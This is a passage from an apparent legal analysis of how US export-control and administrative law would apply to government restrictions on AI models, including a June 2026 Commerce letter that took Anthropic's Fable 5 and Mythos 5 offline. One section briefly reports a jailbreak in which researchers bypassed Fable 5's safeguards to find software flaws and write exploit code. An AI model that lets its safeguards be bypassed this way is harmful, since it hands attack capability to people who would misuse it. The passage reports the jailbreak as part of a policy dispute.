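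The parties would be different too. The states were worried about untraceable guns and had no speech of their own at stake. An AI company would be in Defense Distributed's position, because it would want to publish a file and need a government department's permission.

### Constitutional claims

The Ninth Circuit's phrase "judicially unreviewable" was broader than the case required, because the states had brought only APA claims. ECRA's exemption lists sections of the APA and does not mention the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must make its intent clear if it wants to bar judicial review of constitutional claims.

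A suit by FedEx shows that courts hear such claims under ECRA. Commerce had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment without the required licences, and the company settled for $500,000. It then challenged Commerce's position that a business can owe civil penalties for aiding a violation it did not know about. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the trial court rejected the company's due process claim on the merits, and FedEx did not appeal that part. If Commerce applied the same position to the example rule, a hosting site such as Hugging Face could owe penalties for weights that a user uploaded without the site's knowledge.

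The AI company's main constitutional argument would be that requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Commerce would answer that it was regulating what the file can do, as it said of encryption software in the 1990s. The gun file cases described here did not resolve that dispute, because the Fifth Circuit avoided it and the settlement ended the Texas suit.

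At an emergency hearing on the Thursday, the Fifth Circuit's comparison of harms would favour Commerce. Its case on this point would be stronger than the State Department's was, because the gun files were already circulating, while in the example no downloadable model has the dangerous capability. The trouble is that this reasoning would support almost any temporary ban on publishing online, and temporary bans can last. Defense Distributed waited five years for approval, which it got through a settlement. Courts outside the Fifth Circuit would not have to follow the Fifth Circuit's decision.

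### Ultra vires review

The other surviving route is ultra vires review, which predates the APA and allows a court to stop an official who has plainly exceeded their statutory power. The leading modern case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), where a labour board put professional and other employees in one bargaining unit without first holding the vote of the professionals required by statute. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because the board had violated a specific prohibition.

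The federal appeals court in Washington applied this to ECRA in the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Under its test, a challenger must show three things:

1. Any statutory bar on review is implied rather than express.
2. There is no other procedure for reviewing the claim.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

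The FedEx decision, issued eleven days earlier, put the first condition more precisely: Congress must not have expressly barred *all* judicial review. ECRA expressly bars only review under the APA, so the condition does not defeat every claim under ECRA, although a literal reading might suggest that it does. By the time of the appeal, the government no longer disputed that FedEx met the first two conditions.

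Challengers usually lose on the third condition. In 2020 Commerce accused Changji Esquel, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. The company denied the accusation and argued that the ECRA provision requiring such a list mentions threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not human rights. The D.C. Circuit unanimously answered that another clause lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, provided no law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and nothing clearly prohibited listing a company on that ground.

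The court would not examine whether the evidence supported the listing, because that would restore the review Congress had withdrawn. It also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever count as ultra vires, and it gave the executive extra deference on national security. Moloney (2025), who wants to protect BIS's authority to make these listings, concedes that they often lack transparency and receive limited judicial review.

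The Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025) confirmed how narrow this route is. Texas and a local business challenged a licence to store nuclear waste, but the statute let only parties to the licensing proceeding sue, and neither was one. They argued that they could sue anyway because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to grant the licence. The Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that they had tried to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim". He added that ultra vires review is unavailable where a statute already provides an adequate way to sue or rules out every other way. The three dissenters thought the challengers did qualify as parties and did not defend the ultra vires theory. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reports that at least two legal experts thought the ruling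 could make it harder to challenge presidential actions as well.

### How the test would apply to Version A

The company could sue in Washington, D.C., where the appeals court has accepted that ultra vires claims, which allege that an official acted without legal authority, survive ECRA. If it sued in California, the government would quote the Ninth Circuit's words about unreviewable decisions. The company could reply that ultra vires suits do not traditionally need the government's consent, but it could avoid that dispute by suing in D.C.

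Its most natural argument would be that a power over exports does not cover a US company posting a file on a US website. That would be a serious claim in an ordinary APA case, but here it looks much like the argument that failed in *NRC v. Texas*, because it rests on the limits of Commerce's power rather than on a provision that forbids the rule. Commerce would also rely on the "any other action" clause.

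The company would do better to rely on a specific command in ECRA. One candidate is section 4817's comment period, if Commerce skipped it. The reading that requires comments first fits the words better, but the company could still lose because the D.C. Circuit held that tools for resolving ambiguity in close cases do not establish a clear and mandatory prohibition. The company would have a clearer claim if Commerce failed to notify the two congressional committees before amending the EAR. But ECRA tells the government to give notice, whereas the arms export statute says the government "may not" remove an item without it, so the omission is harder to describe as violating a prohibition.

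ECRA prohibits Commerce from controlling informational materials under section 4817. To use this prohibition, the company would have to show that model weights clearly count as informational materials, and no court has settled that. Commerce could also try to avoid the prohibition by relying on ECRA's general powers.

The company could not win an ultra vires claim by proving that the government had misjudged the model, for example that CAISI's test was faulty and the model could not break into widely used software. It also could not count on winning if Commerce forgot to amend section 734.7 and left published files outside the EAR, because the restriction would then breach only Commerce's own regulation. The company could instead post the weights and raise the regulation as a defence if the government sought penalties. That would be a strong defence, but few companies would want to test it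 because ECRA also makes wilful violations a crime.

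## The June 2026 export control letter to Anthropic

The government has used ECRA once to cut off access to AI models. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take two models offline worldwide for 18 days. A customer sued, but the dispute ended before any court decided whether Commerce had the power to do this. Anthropic does not publish its weights, so the episode is only a partial guide to the example rule. Still, such a letter is the fastest tool Commerce has, and Lutnick could send it without writing a rule.

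### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected users, but has more safeguards (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, Anthropic needed a licence until further notice to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That term includes people inside the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so the restriction covered some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

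The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it could not sort its users by nationality. By midnight it had switched both models off for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing.

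Company staff and officials then talked almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

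A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

### How an is-informed letter works

An exporter normally finds out whether it needs a licence by checking its product, the destination and the buyer against published regulations. An is-informed letter adds a licence requirement that does not appear in those regulations. BIS usually sends the letter privately, and the company must comply as soon as it is informed, even if the product needed no licence the day before.

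ECRA requires Commerce to maintain a process for informing people that they need a licence, either individually or by amending its regulations (50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(15)). The EAR contain several provisions for such notices, each linked to a particular danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence.

A letter therefore applies an existing regulatory power to a named company. It needs no rulemaking, because ECRA exempts it from the APA's procedural requirements whether a court calls it a rule or an order. It also needs no notice in the Federal Register, because the company has already received it.

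BIS had used these letters for years, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says they often come before broader public restrictions. In August 2022, BIS told the chip designer Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced chips to China, and about six weeks later it issued a public rule for the whole industry. The earlier letters concerned particular counterparties or countries, while Lutnick's covered every foreigner, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

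### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown identifies two provisions behind the June 12 letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, the power over emerging technologies. BIS relied on section 4817 for its August 2022 rule on chip design software. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, cites an export control expert who said Commerce had never used this power before, which can be right only about its use in a letter.

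The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR when BIS finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence organisations in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Lutnick needed a control that was both worldwide and immediate, and neither Section 744.22 nor Section 4817 clearly authorizes one. Commerce can use Section 744.22 without first identifying an emerging technology, but that section covers only a short list of countries, and the letter also shut out users in Canada and Britain. Section 4817 is not limited to listed countries, but Commerce may have had to take comments before using it.

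The best argument for applying section 744.22 worldwide is that a user in Canada could pass access on to someone in China. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using such a finding to justify a licence requirement that covers every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Both provisions also require an export or transfer of something the EAR cover, and it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's questions from a server counts as one.

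### The government's case and Anthropic's

The factual dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Spencer Fane, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, used the model to find software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit them.

David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, gave the administration's account, which Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the letter was a reluctant last resort against a company that prioritised keeping a consumer product on sale. Semafor reports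 that officials were separately worried about Mythos, which they thought Anthropic had given to partners with overly close links to China.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had received only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

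Anthropic's strongest argument is the comparison with other models. Restricting one company does little for security if its competitors sell models with the same capability, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. A court applying the APA would expect the government to explain why it treated the companies differently, but ECRA removes this kind of review.

Later events somewhat support the government's case. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". So the company could do much of what officials said they had asked for. But this does not show that officials needed a worldwide shutdown to get it, or that the original flaw was serious.

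Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent and fair process for using that power. The administration's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary framework for testing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute argues that the letter imposed the mandatory licensing the order had ruled out. The letter and the order were inconsistent, but a company probably could not have won a case on that ground, because an executive order does not limit a power Congress has granted by statute and rarely gives outsiders a right to sue.

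### What the head of BIS told Congress

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter at his July hearing before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global reports that he said the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI.

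Kessler's answer on interagency review fits section 744.22 better than section 4817, which has its own interagency process. On June 18, the four House members asked Lutnick about that process and whether Commerce had tested competing models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard.

Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A letter to one company can therefore influence others. On June 26, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request.

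### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic complied with the letter and did not challenge it in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged it on June 23 in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion depended on Anthropic's models for its platform and had some Canadian developers working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the directive and to block enforcement in the meantime.

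MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) and Harvard Law Review between them describe these claims:

- Commerce exceeded its power under ECRA, because access to a model through the cloud does not release the technology behind it.
- The directive went beyond what IEEPA allows. Legion also argued that the restriction covered informational materials, which IEEPA protects.
- The directive violated the APA.

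The APA claim would have immediately faced ECRA's exemption from the APA. The claim about cloud access rested on a serious reading of the statute, but the D.C. Circuit requires a plaintiff bringing an ultra vires claim to show that the agency violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, which is hard to show in a dispute over the meaning of "release." The argument about informational materials was more promising because section 4817, which Lutnick had cited, does contain a prohibition, though it is unsettled whether that prohibition covers a model, let alone access to one.

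Government lawyers might also have made the weak argument that Legion's American employees lost access because of Anthropic's decision rather than the letter. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court let plaintiffs sue over harm caused by other people's predictable reactions to a government decision, and a company with 90 minutes and no way to check nationality was likely to cut off access for everyone.

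Legion dropped the suit after access to the models returned, so the case ended without a decision on whether the letter was lawful. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said other companies that build on American AI face the same threat until policymakers write enforceable rules.

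### Whether withdrawing an order ends the case

If Legion had continued, the government would have asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot. A federal case becomes moot when a ruling could no longer give the plaintiff any effective relief, and after June 30 there was no licence requirement left to cancel. Legion could not have avoided dismissal by adding an APA claim for its losses, because the APA does not allow claims for money damages against the government.

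Mootness doctrine has an exception for defendants who voluntarily stop the disputed conduct. Without it, an agency could issue an order, withdraw it when sued, and reissue it once the judge had closed the case. A defendant who claims that voluntary cessation has made a case moot must show that nobody can reasonably expect the conduct to resume.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to a national security decision in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued over his placement on the No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from flying. He alleged that FBI agents had offered to take him off the list if he informed on his mosque. In 2016, during the lawsuit, the government removed him without explaining why. An official later declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information", and the government argued that this ended the case.

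The Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the defendant's burden is "formidable" and that the government bears it just as a private party does. The declaration did not disclose why the government had listed Fikre, so it could not show that he would stay off the list if he did the same things again. His years off the list did not prove the case moot either. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, added that the government does not always have to reveal classified information to prove that a case is moot.

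Commerce would have struggled to meet that standard. The official in *Fikre* made a limited promise, whereas Lutnick reserved the right in his June 30 letter to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Commerce never conceded that it lacked the power to impose the requirement, and Kessler's testimony two weeks later suggested that the department was willing to use that power again.

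The government's best reply would have been that Lutnick acted because Anthropic had improved its safeguards, and that any future letter would respond to different facts. That partly distinguishes the case from *Fikre*. But Legion's main objection, that Commerce cannot license remote access to a model at all, did not depend on those safeguards, so a judge could well have let the case continue.

Legion would have gained little from that. With Fable 5 back online, Legion could no longer show the immediate harm that a preliminary injunction requires, and it would have been paying for a long lawsuit over a restriction that might never return. Courts also recognise an exception to mootness for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". That exception suits an order lasting 18 days, but Legion would have had to show a reasonable expectation of facing the same restriction again.

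### What carries over to open weights

In the example, Commerce could send the company a letter on Monday evening without waiting for Thursday's Federal Register. Speed would matter much more than it did in June, when the restriction worked even though Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 came out.

The letter would bind the company that held the weights but not people who had already downloaded them. BIS could also write to Hugging Face and other known hosts, but not to people it has not identified. Section 744.22 also allows BIS to inform exporters through the Federal Register, but a notice addressed to everyone would be nearly the same as the example rule.

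ECRA would support a rule restricting the release of model weights better than it supported the June letter. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. A foreigner who downloads weights receives the whole model, whereas Fable 5 users received only the model's answers. Commerce would still have to answer Mayer Brown's objection to the June letter, which is that ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not say which item.

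Applying section 744.22 to published weights would also be easier to justify. A Russian or Chinese intelligence agency could download the file as easily as anyone else, and the developer could not prevent it. The risk therefore supports a worldwide licence requirement better than it did for Fable 5, where Anthropic could at least refuse accounts and monitor use.

However, a letter is weaker than a rule against the exclusion for published software in section 734.7. Commerce cannot amend a regulation by writing to one company, so a recipient that released its model openly could still rely on the exclusion. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on it too. That seems doubtful for Fable 5, because Anthropic sold access to the model and never distributed the software.

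Mootness would also work differently for open weights. Commerce could have reimposed the restriction on Fable 5 the week after withdrawing it. If Commerce withdrew a letter about open weights and the company then published them, no later letter could recall them, and a suit over that release would probably be permanently moot. The company could avoid that result only by showing that it planned to publish other models that Commerce was likely to block on the same theory.

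## The foreign affairs exemption from notice and comment

Commerce could issue Version A, or send a letter, without public comment because ECRA sets most of the APA aside. The APA still applies to Version B, so Commerce would need one of the APA's own exemptions, and its lawyers would probably try the one for foreign affairs. Posting a model's weights makes them available in every country at once, and the government has long treated export controls as part of foreign relations. But the example rule would also stop one American from giving the weights to another, and courts have grown wary of agencies that skip public comment whenever a rule has some effect abroad.

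### The text and the committee reports

One of Section 553's exceptions covers a rule only "to the extent that" it involves a "military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An exempt rule needs no proposal, comment period or 30-day wait before it takes effect.

A court can still review the substance of a rule that falls under the exemption. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue 2026), a survey of how the APA applies to national security agencies, gives the example of Luokung, a Chinese company that the Defense Department listed as a Chinese military company. In 2021 a judge found that the listing was probably arbitrary and beyond the department's power.

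The exemption covers functions rather than agencies. Donohue recounts that President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed an earlier agency procedure bill, partly because it failed to protect civilian departments, such as Commerce, that did defence work and might need to issue rules quickly. The 1946 Act exempted no agency by name. In its 1947 manual on the Act, the Justice Department interpreted the exemption to cover functions "exercised by any agency", so Commerce can claim it as readily as the State Department can.

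The words "to the extent" make the exemption partial. If a rule mixes foreign affairs with domestic matters, the agency must still take comments on the domestic matters.

In 1945, the Senate committee warned against interpreting the foreign affairs exemption "loosely" to cover everything the government does that extends beyond the country's borders. The committee meant only matters that affect relations with other governments so much that, for example, public rulemaking would "clearly provoke definitely undesirable international consequences". The House committee used nearly identical language in its 1946 report and described the Act's exceptions as applying only where the exempt subject is "clearly and directly involved".

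Courts turned these phrases into two tests and, Donohue finds, alternate between them. Judges applying the "clearly and directly" test look at what the rule does, while those applying the "undesirable consequences" test ask what would happen abroad if the agency took comments first.

### Rules that directly involve foreign affairs

*Mast Industries v. Regan* (1984) is an early case on the "clearly and directly" test. Without taking comments, customs officials had issued regulations defining which imports counted against quotas in agreements with other countries. The Court of International Trade rejected the challengers' argument that the exemption covered only diplomacy, because Congress had considered that limit and dropped it. The court also refused to require proof of bad consequences, because the Senate committee had mentioned them only as an example. It held that the exemption applied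 because the regulations enforced limits agreed with other governments.

The federal appeals court in Washington has applied the exemption only once, in a case with similar logic. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Peña* (1994), the United States had agreed with Mexico to recognise each other's commercial driving licences, and the Federal Highway Administration implemented the agreement by adding a sentence to a footnote. Comments could not have changed much, since the United States had already committed itself. Another appeals court reached the same result in 2010 for a State Department decision that exempted foreign diplomats' housing from local property tax.

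The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the government in *E.B. v. U.S. Department of State* (2022), which sets out the test in detail. The State Department runs a visa lottery for people from countries that have sent few immigrants to the United States. In June 2019 it began requiring entrants to hold a valid passport, to reduce fraud, and put the rule into effect immediately under the foreign affairs exemption. Two Africans who could not afford a passport just to enter a lottery sued, along with their relatives in the United States.

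Judge Timothy Kelly used a 1945 dictionary to define "foreign affairs" and "function", and concluded that a rule qualifies only if it clearly and directly involves "activities or actions characteristic to the conduct of international relations". The department argued that the lottery was a tool of diplomacy because it created goodwill overseas. Kelly answered that the test applies to the rule, not the wider programme, and that goodwill is only a preliminary to diplomacy. He cancelled the passport rule. In *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020), he had already rejected the exemption for an interim final rule on asylum, holding that a rule must do more than implicate foreign affairs.

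Commerce will struggle to use the exemption under these rulings. The State Department could not use it even for a visa rule that applied to foreigners, whereas Commerce's rule would apply to American software companies.

Kelly also gave three reasons for rejecting the "undesirable consequences" test. The test comes from a committee report, not the statute. It would make the exemption redundant, because an agency that could prove such consequences would already have good cause to skip comment. Finally, the Second Circuit applies the test only to rules that affect foreign relations indirectly, while D.C. Circuit precedent requires direct involvement in every case.

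Donohue finds the first reason mystifying because the phrase "clearly and directly" also comes from a committee report. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but as a trial judge Kelly also had to follow the appeals court above him, which had used those words in 1978 to interpret the neighbouring exemption for government benefits.

### Rules where public comment could cause harm abroad

Courts that look at consequences have been more willing to apply the exemption, mostly in a crisis. In *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980), an Iranian challenged an immigration directive issued after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took more than fifty Americans hostage. The Ninth Circuit held that the directive was exempt because the immigration commissioner was carrying out President Carter's response to the crisis. But it warned that the exemption would become "distended" if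 it covered immigration measures generally.

*American Association of Exporters and Importers v. United States* (1985) concerned trade, not hostages or war. A federal committee had imposed textile quotas without notice to stop imports from disrupting the market. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, reasoned that advance notice would worsen the disruption, presumably because importers could have rushed goods in before the quotas began. The court added that a 30-day wait would hamper the President's conduct of foreign policy.

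This is probably the most useful precedent for Commerce, since an AI developer with 30 days' warning could publish its weights on the first day. But the comparison is weakened because the committee drew part of its authority from the President's foreign affairs power, and its quotas applied to goods from abroad.

*Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008) concerned a programme set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which required certain male visitors over 16 to register and give fingerprints. The appeals court in New York found three undesirable consequences of taking comments first:

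1. Officials might reveal foreign intelligence when they explained why they considered some of a country's citizens a threat.
2. A public debate about which countries' citizens were dangerous might damage relations with those countries.
3. The process would be slow, which would make it harder to gather intelligence and prepare for an attack.

The first two reasons depend on what officials would have to say in public. The third concerns only delay, and if a court accepted it alone, almost any urgent security rule could qualify for the exemption.

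The same court had rejected the exemption in *Zhang v. Slattery* (1995). In January 1990 the Attorney General had published an interim rule on asylum for people fleeing forced abortion or sterilisation under China's one-child policy. The court found no evidence in the record that public comment would have caused harm abroad. It admitted that judges are poorly placed to gauge foreign sensitivities, but Americans had been debating the subject for more than six months before the rule came out.

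The trade court applied the test strictly in the *Section 301 Cases* (2022), which arose from President Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. The government pointed to its negotiations with China, but the court said that a connection with negotiations was not enough and that officials had to explain how taking comments would cause undesirable consequences. It noted that the two countries reached a trade agreement only after the tariff lists came out. Donohue records that the Federal Circuit affirmed the decision in 2025. The court that issued the 2020 gun files injunction also rejected the exemption for lack of evidence of such consequences.

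Donohue argues that courts have narrowed the exemption over time. She writes that since 1950 they appear to have applied it to immigration in only two contexts, the hostage crisis and the aftermath of September 11. Her notes mention a third, a 2023 ruling on measures adopted after US troops suddenly left Afghanistan and the embassy closed. In all three, officials could point to a particular crisis abroad. An emergency about an American AI model would need a comparable foreign element to qualify.

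### Military functions

The exemption also covers military functions, even when a civilian agency performs them. Donohue describes a 2003 case in which two fishermen ignored Coast Guard warnings and headed towards a Navy bombing range. They argued that the security zone was invalid because nobody had taken comments on it. The appeals court rejected this argument because keeping boats away from a bombing range is directly related to military action.

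The Ninth Circuit limited the exemption in *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995). The Energy Department had claimed it for a rule about contractors who guarded a nuclear weapons site, but the court thought the guards' work was too remote from any military function. The court also said that the department's theory would extend even to window washers.

Commerce would have little chance of success under the military half of the exemption. A licence requirement for posting a general-purpose model regulates a civilian business, even if an enemy's army might download it. The argument would be stronger for a model that a contractor had trained for US forces to use in combat.

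### The Secretary of State's determination

In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to settle the scope of the exemption for every agency. His five-paragraph determination (Federal Register, 2025) declares that all federal efforts to control what crosses the border, whether people or "goods, services, data, technology, and other items", are a foreign affairs function under the APA. Model weights are both data and technology, so on this view a rule controlling their export would need no public comment.

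Rubio reasoned that the government's first priority in foreign affairs is protecting citizens from external threats. He counted the flow of weapons and technology across the border as one of those threats and the enforcement of export controls as one of the responses. He also relied on the State Department's leading role among federal agencies in foreign policy.

This argument has some merit. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court described the President as the nation's sole organ in international relations, and governments use export restrictions as a tool of diplomacy. Judges also admit, as in *Zhang*, that they know less than diplomats about how foreign governments will react. But Congress passed the APA ten years after *Curtiss-Wright* and still required public comment on rules with effects abroad, unless they involve a foreign affairs function.

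Jacobs (2025), in *Rubio Declares Most Immigration Actions Exempt from Federal Notice-and-Comment Requirements*, expected the determination to exempt most changes to immigration rules from notice and comment. Cassidy Levy Kent's *"Foreign Affairs" Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules* (2025) says it lays the groundwork for issuing new customs and trade rules without comment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says it appears to give BIS "additional cover" for its practice of putting rules into effect immediately and correcting them later. BIS hardly needs that cover under ECRA, which already exempts it. The determination would matter more to an agency using another statute, as in Version B.

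Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, predict that courts will reject the determination. They point out that nearly every agency now regulates something with an international element, so the determination would affect rules on everything "from tomatoes to titanium to telecommunications". They also see a tactical purpose, since anyone seeking an emergency order against a rule must show that they will probably win, and a plausible claim to the exemption makes that harder. By their count, courts set aside agency action in 192 of 246 challenges during the first Trump administration, mostly because agencies had broken procedural rules or reasoned badly.

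Their prediction is probably right, because Rubio's reading is close to the one the Senate committee warned against in 1945, under which anything that crosses the border counts as foreign affairs. Claussen and Meyer add that his timing was poor, because the Supreme Court had told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. Donohue points out that even before 2024, courts did not defer in that way to agencies' readings of the APA, which regulates how agencies behave, and this weakens Rubio's position further.

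A judge would give more weight to a factual finding. If the Secretary of State explained that public debate about a particular rule would damage a particular negotiation, few judges would contradict that without evidence. The determination contains no such finding about any rule.

### The *Amica* decision

A year later, another agency tried to use the exemption for a rule with mostly domestic effects. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), five legal aid groups went to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to challenge an interim final rule from the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts. The rule cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to ten. It also required the office's appeals board to dismiss every appeal unless a majority of its members voted within ten days to hear it.

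The office argued that faster deportations would discourage unlawful migration, and that acting immediately would build momentum with foreign governments on border security. Judge Randolph Moss rejected the exemption under both tests. The rule applied only to proceedings in the United States, under US law, about people already in the country. If the need to impress foreign partners were enough, he wrote, agencies could make the same argument for almost any immigration rule, and for rules in other fields "from aviation to the environment". He also rejected the claim that public comment would cause harm, because the office had not plausibly explained the harm and was taking comments on the rule at the time.

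Moss rejected the exemption without mentioning Rubio's determination, so he did not explain what force it has. The result is hard to reconcile with the determination, however, which covers every federal effort to control the "status, entry, and exit of people". A rule about deportation appeals fits that description, so the office would have won on this point if the determination had settled the question.

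Judge Moss interpreted the APA's exemptions himself but gave appropriate deference to the agency's factual findings and expert judgments. Under this approach, an agency can offer evidence about foreign relations, but a general declaration that a whole field is exempt would carry little weight.

The groups sued on February 26, 2026, and Moss ruled on March 8, the day before the rule was due to take effect. He could move quickly because whether an agency may skip comment is a narrow legal question that a judge can often answer from the rule's text. The AI company would want a ruling within a day, but it could make the same request. Moss cancelled the main provisions and let some minor ones stand under a separate exemption for agencies' internal procedures. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* listed the case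 as ongoing in April 2026. Moss's ruling does not bind other judges because it is a trial court decision.

### How Version B would fare

As written, Version B would probably fail the "clearly and directly" test. It requires private companies to get a licence before offering a file for download. It does not implement an agreement with another country, and it would apply even if everyone who wanted the file were an American in the United States.

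Commerce could reply that the rule is an export restriction in substance. A user in Moscow can use an open download link as easily as one in Ohio, so officials cannot keep the weights from foreigners without also stopping public release to Americans. But the danger CAISI found does not depend on the user's nationality. A criminal in Ohio could use the model to break into a hospital's computers, and a rule meant to prevent that is domestic safety regulation with effects abroad.

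If Version B rested on IEEPA, Commerce would also point to sanctions. Donohue notes that in 1989 a court accepted the exemption for measures extending sanctions against apartheid to Namibia. But sanctions target foreign governments or named foreign people and companies, while the example rule targets American developers and hosting sites and names no foreigner.

Commerce could improve its chances with a narrower rule that required a licence only for offering the weights to people abroad or posting them without checking who downloads them, much as the encryption rules of the 1990s did. The company could then still give the model to American hospitals and researchers who identified themselves, but it could not go ahead with Friday's open release. Because this rule would not ban purely domestic transfers, the words "to the extent" would be less of an obstacle. The government would have to trust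 the American recipients not to leak the file, and a judge might still hold that licensing a private company's exports is not the conduct of international relations.

Under the broad version, a judge could not easily save the part about exports, because the example rule has a single ban that covers Americans and foreigners alike. In *Amica*, Judge Moss could keep some provisions because they were separate from the ones he vacated.

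A court using the "undesirable consequences" test would need evidence that taking comments would cause harm, not just evidence that the model is dangerous. Commerce could connect the two by arguing that the company would publish the weights during the comment period. The textile case and the third reason in *Rajah* support counting delay as a harm. But the harm also has to be international, and the Senate committee was thinking of relations with other governments. An attack by private hackers on American hospitals could be disastrous without affecting those relations.

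An agreement with other countries to hold back models of this kind would help Commerce most, because a rule carrying it out would resemble the one in *Peña* and could pass both tests. A request from an allied government for time to repair its power stations would also help greatly under the consequences test. So would intelligence that a particular foreign service planned to use the model, if Commerce could not explain the rule publicly without revealing that intelligence.

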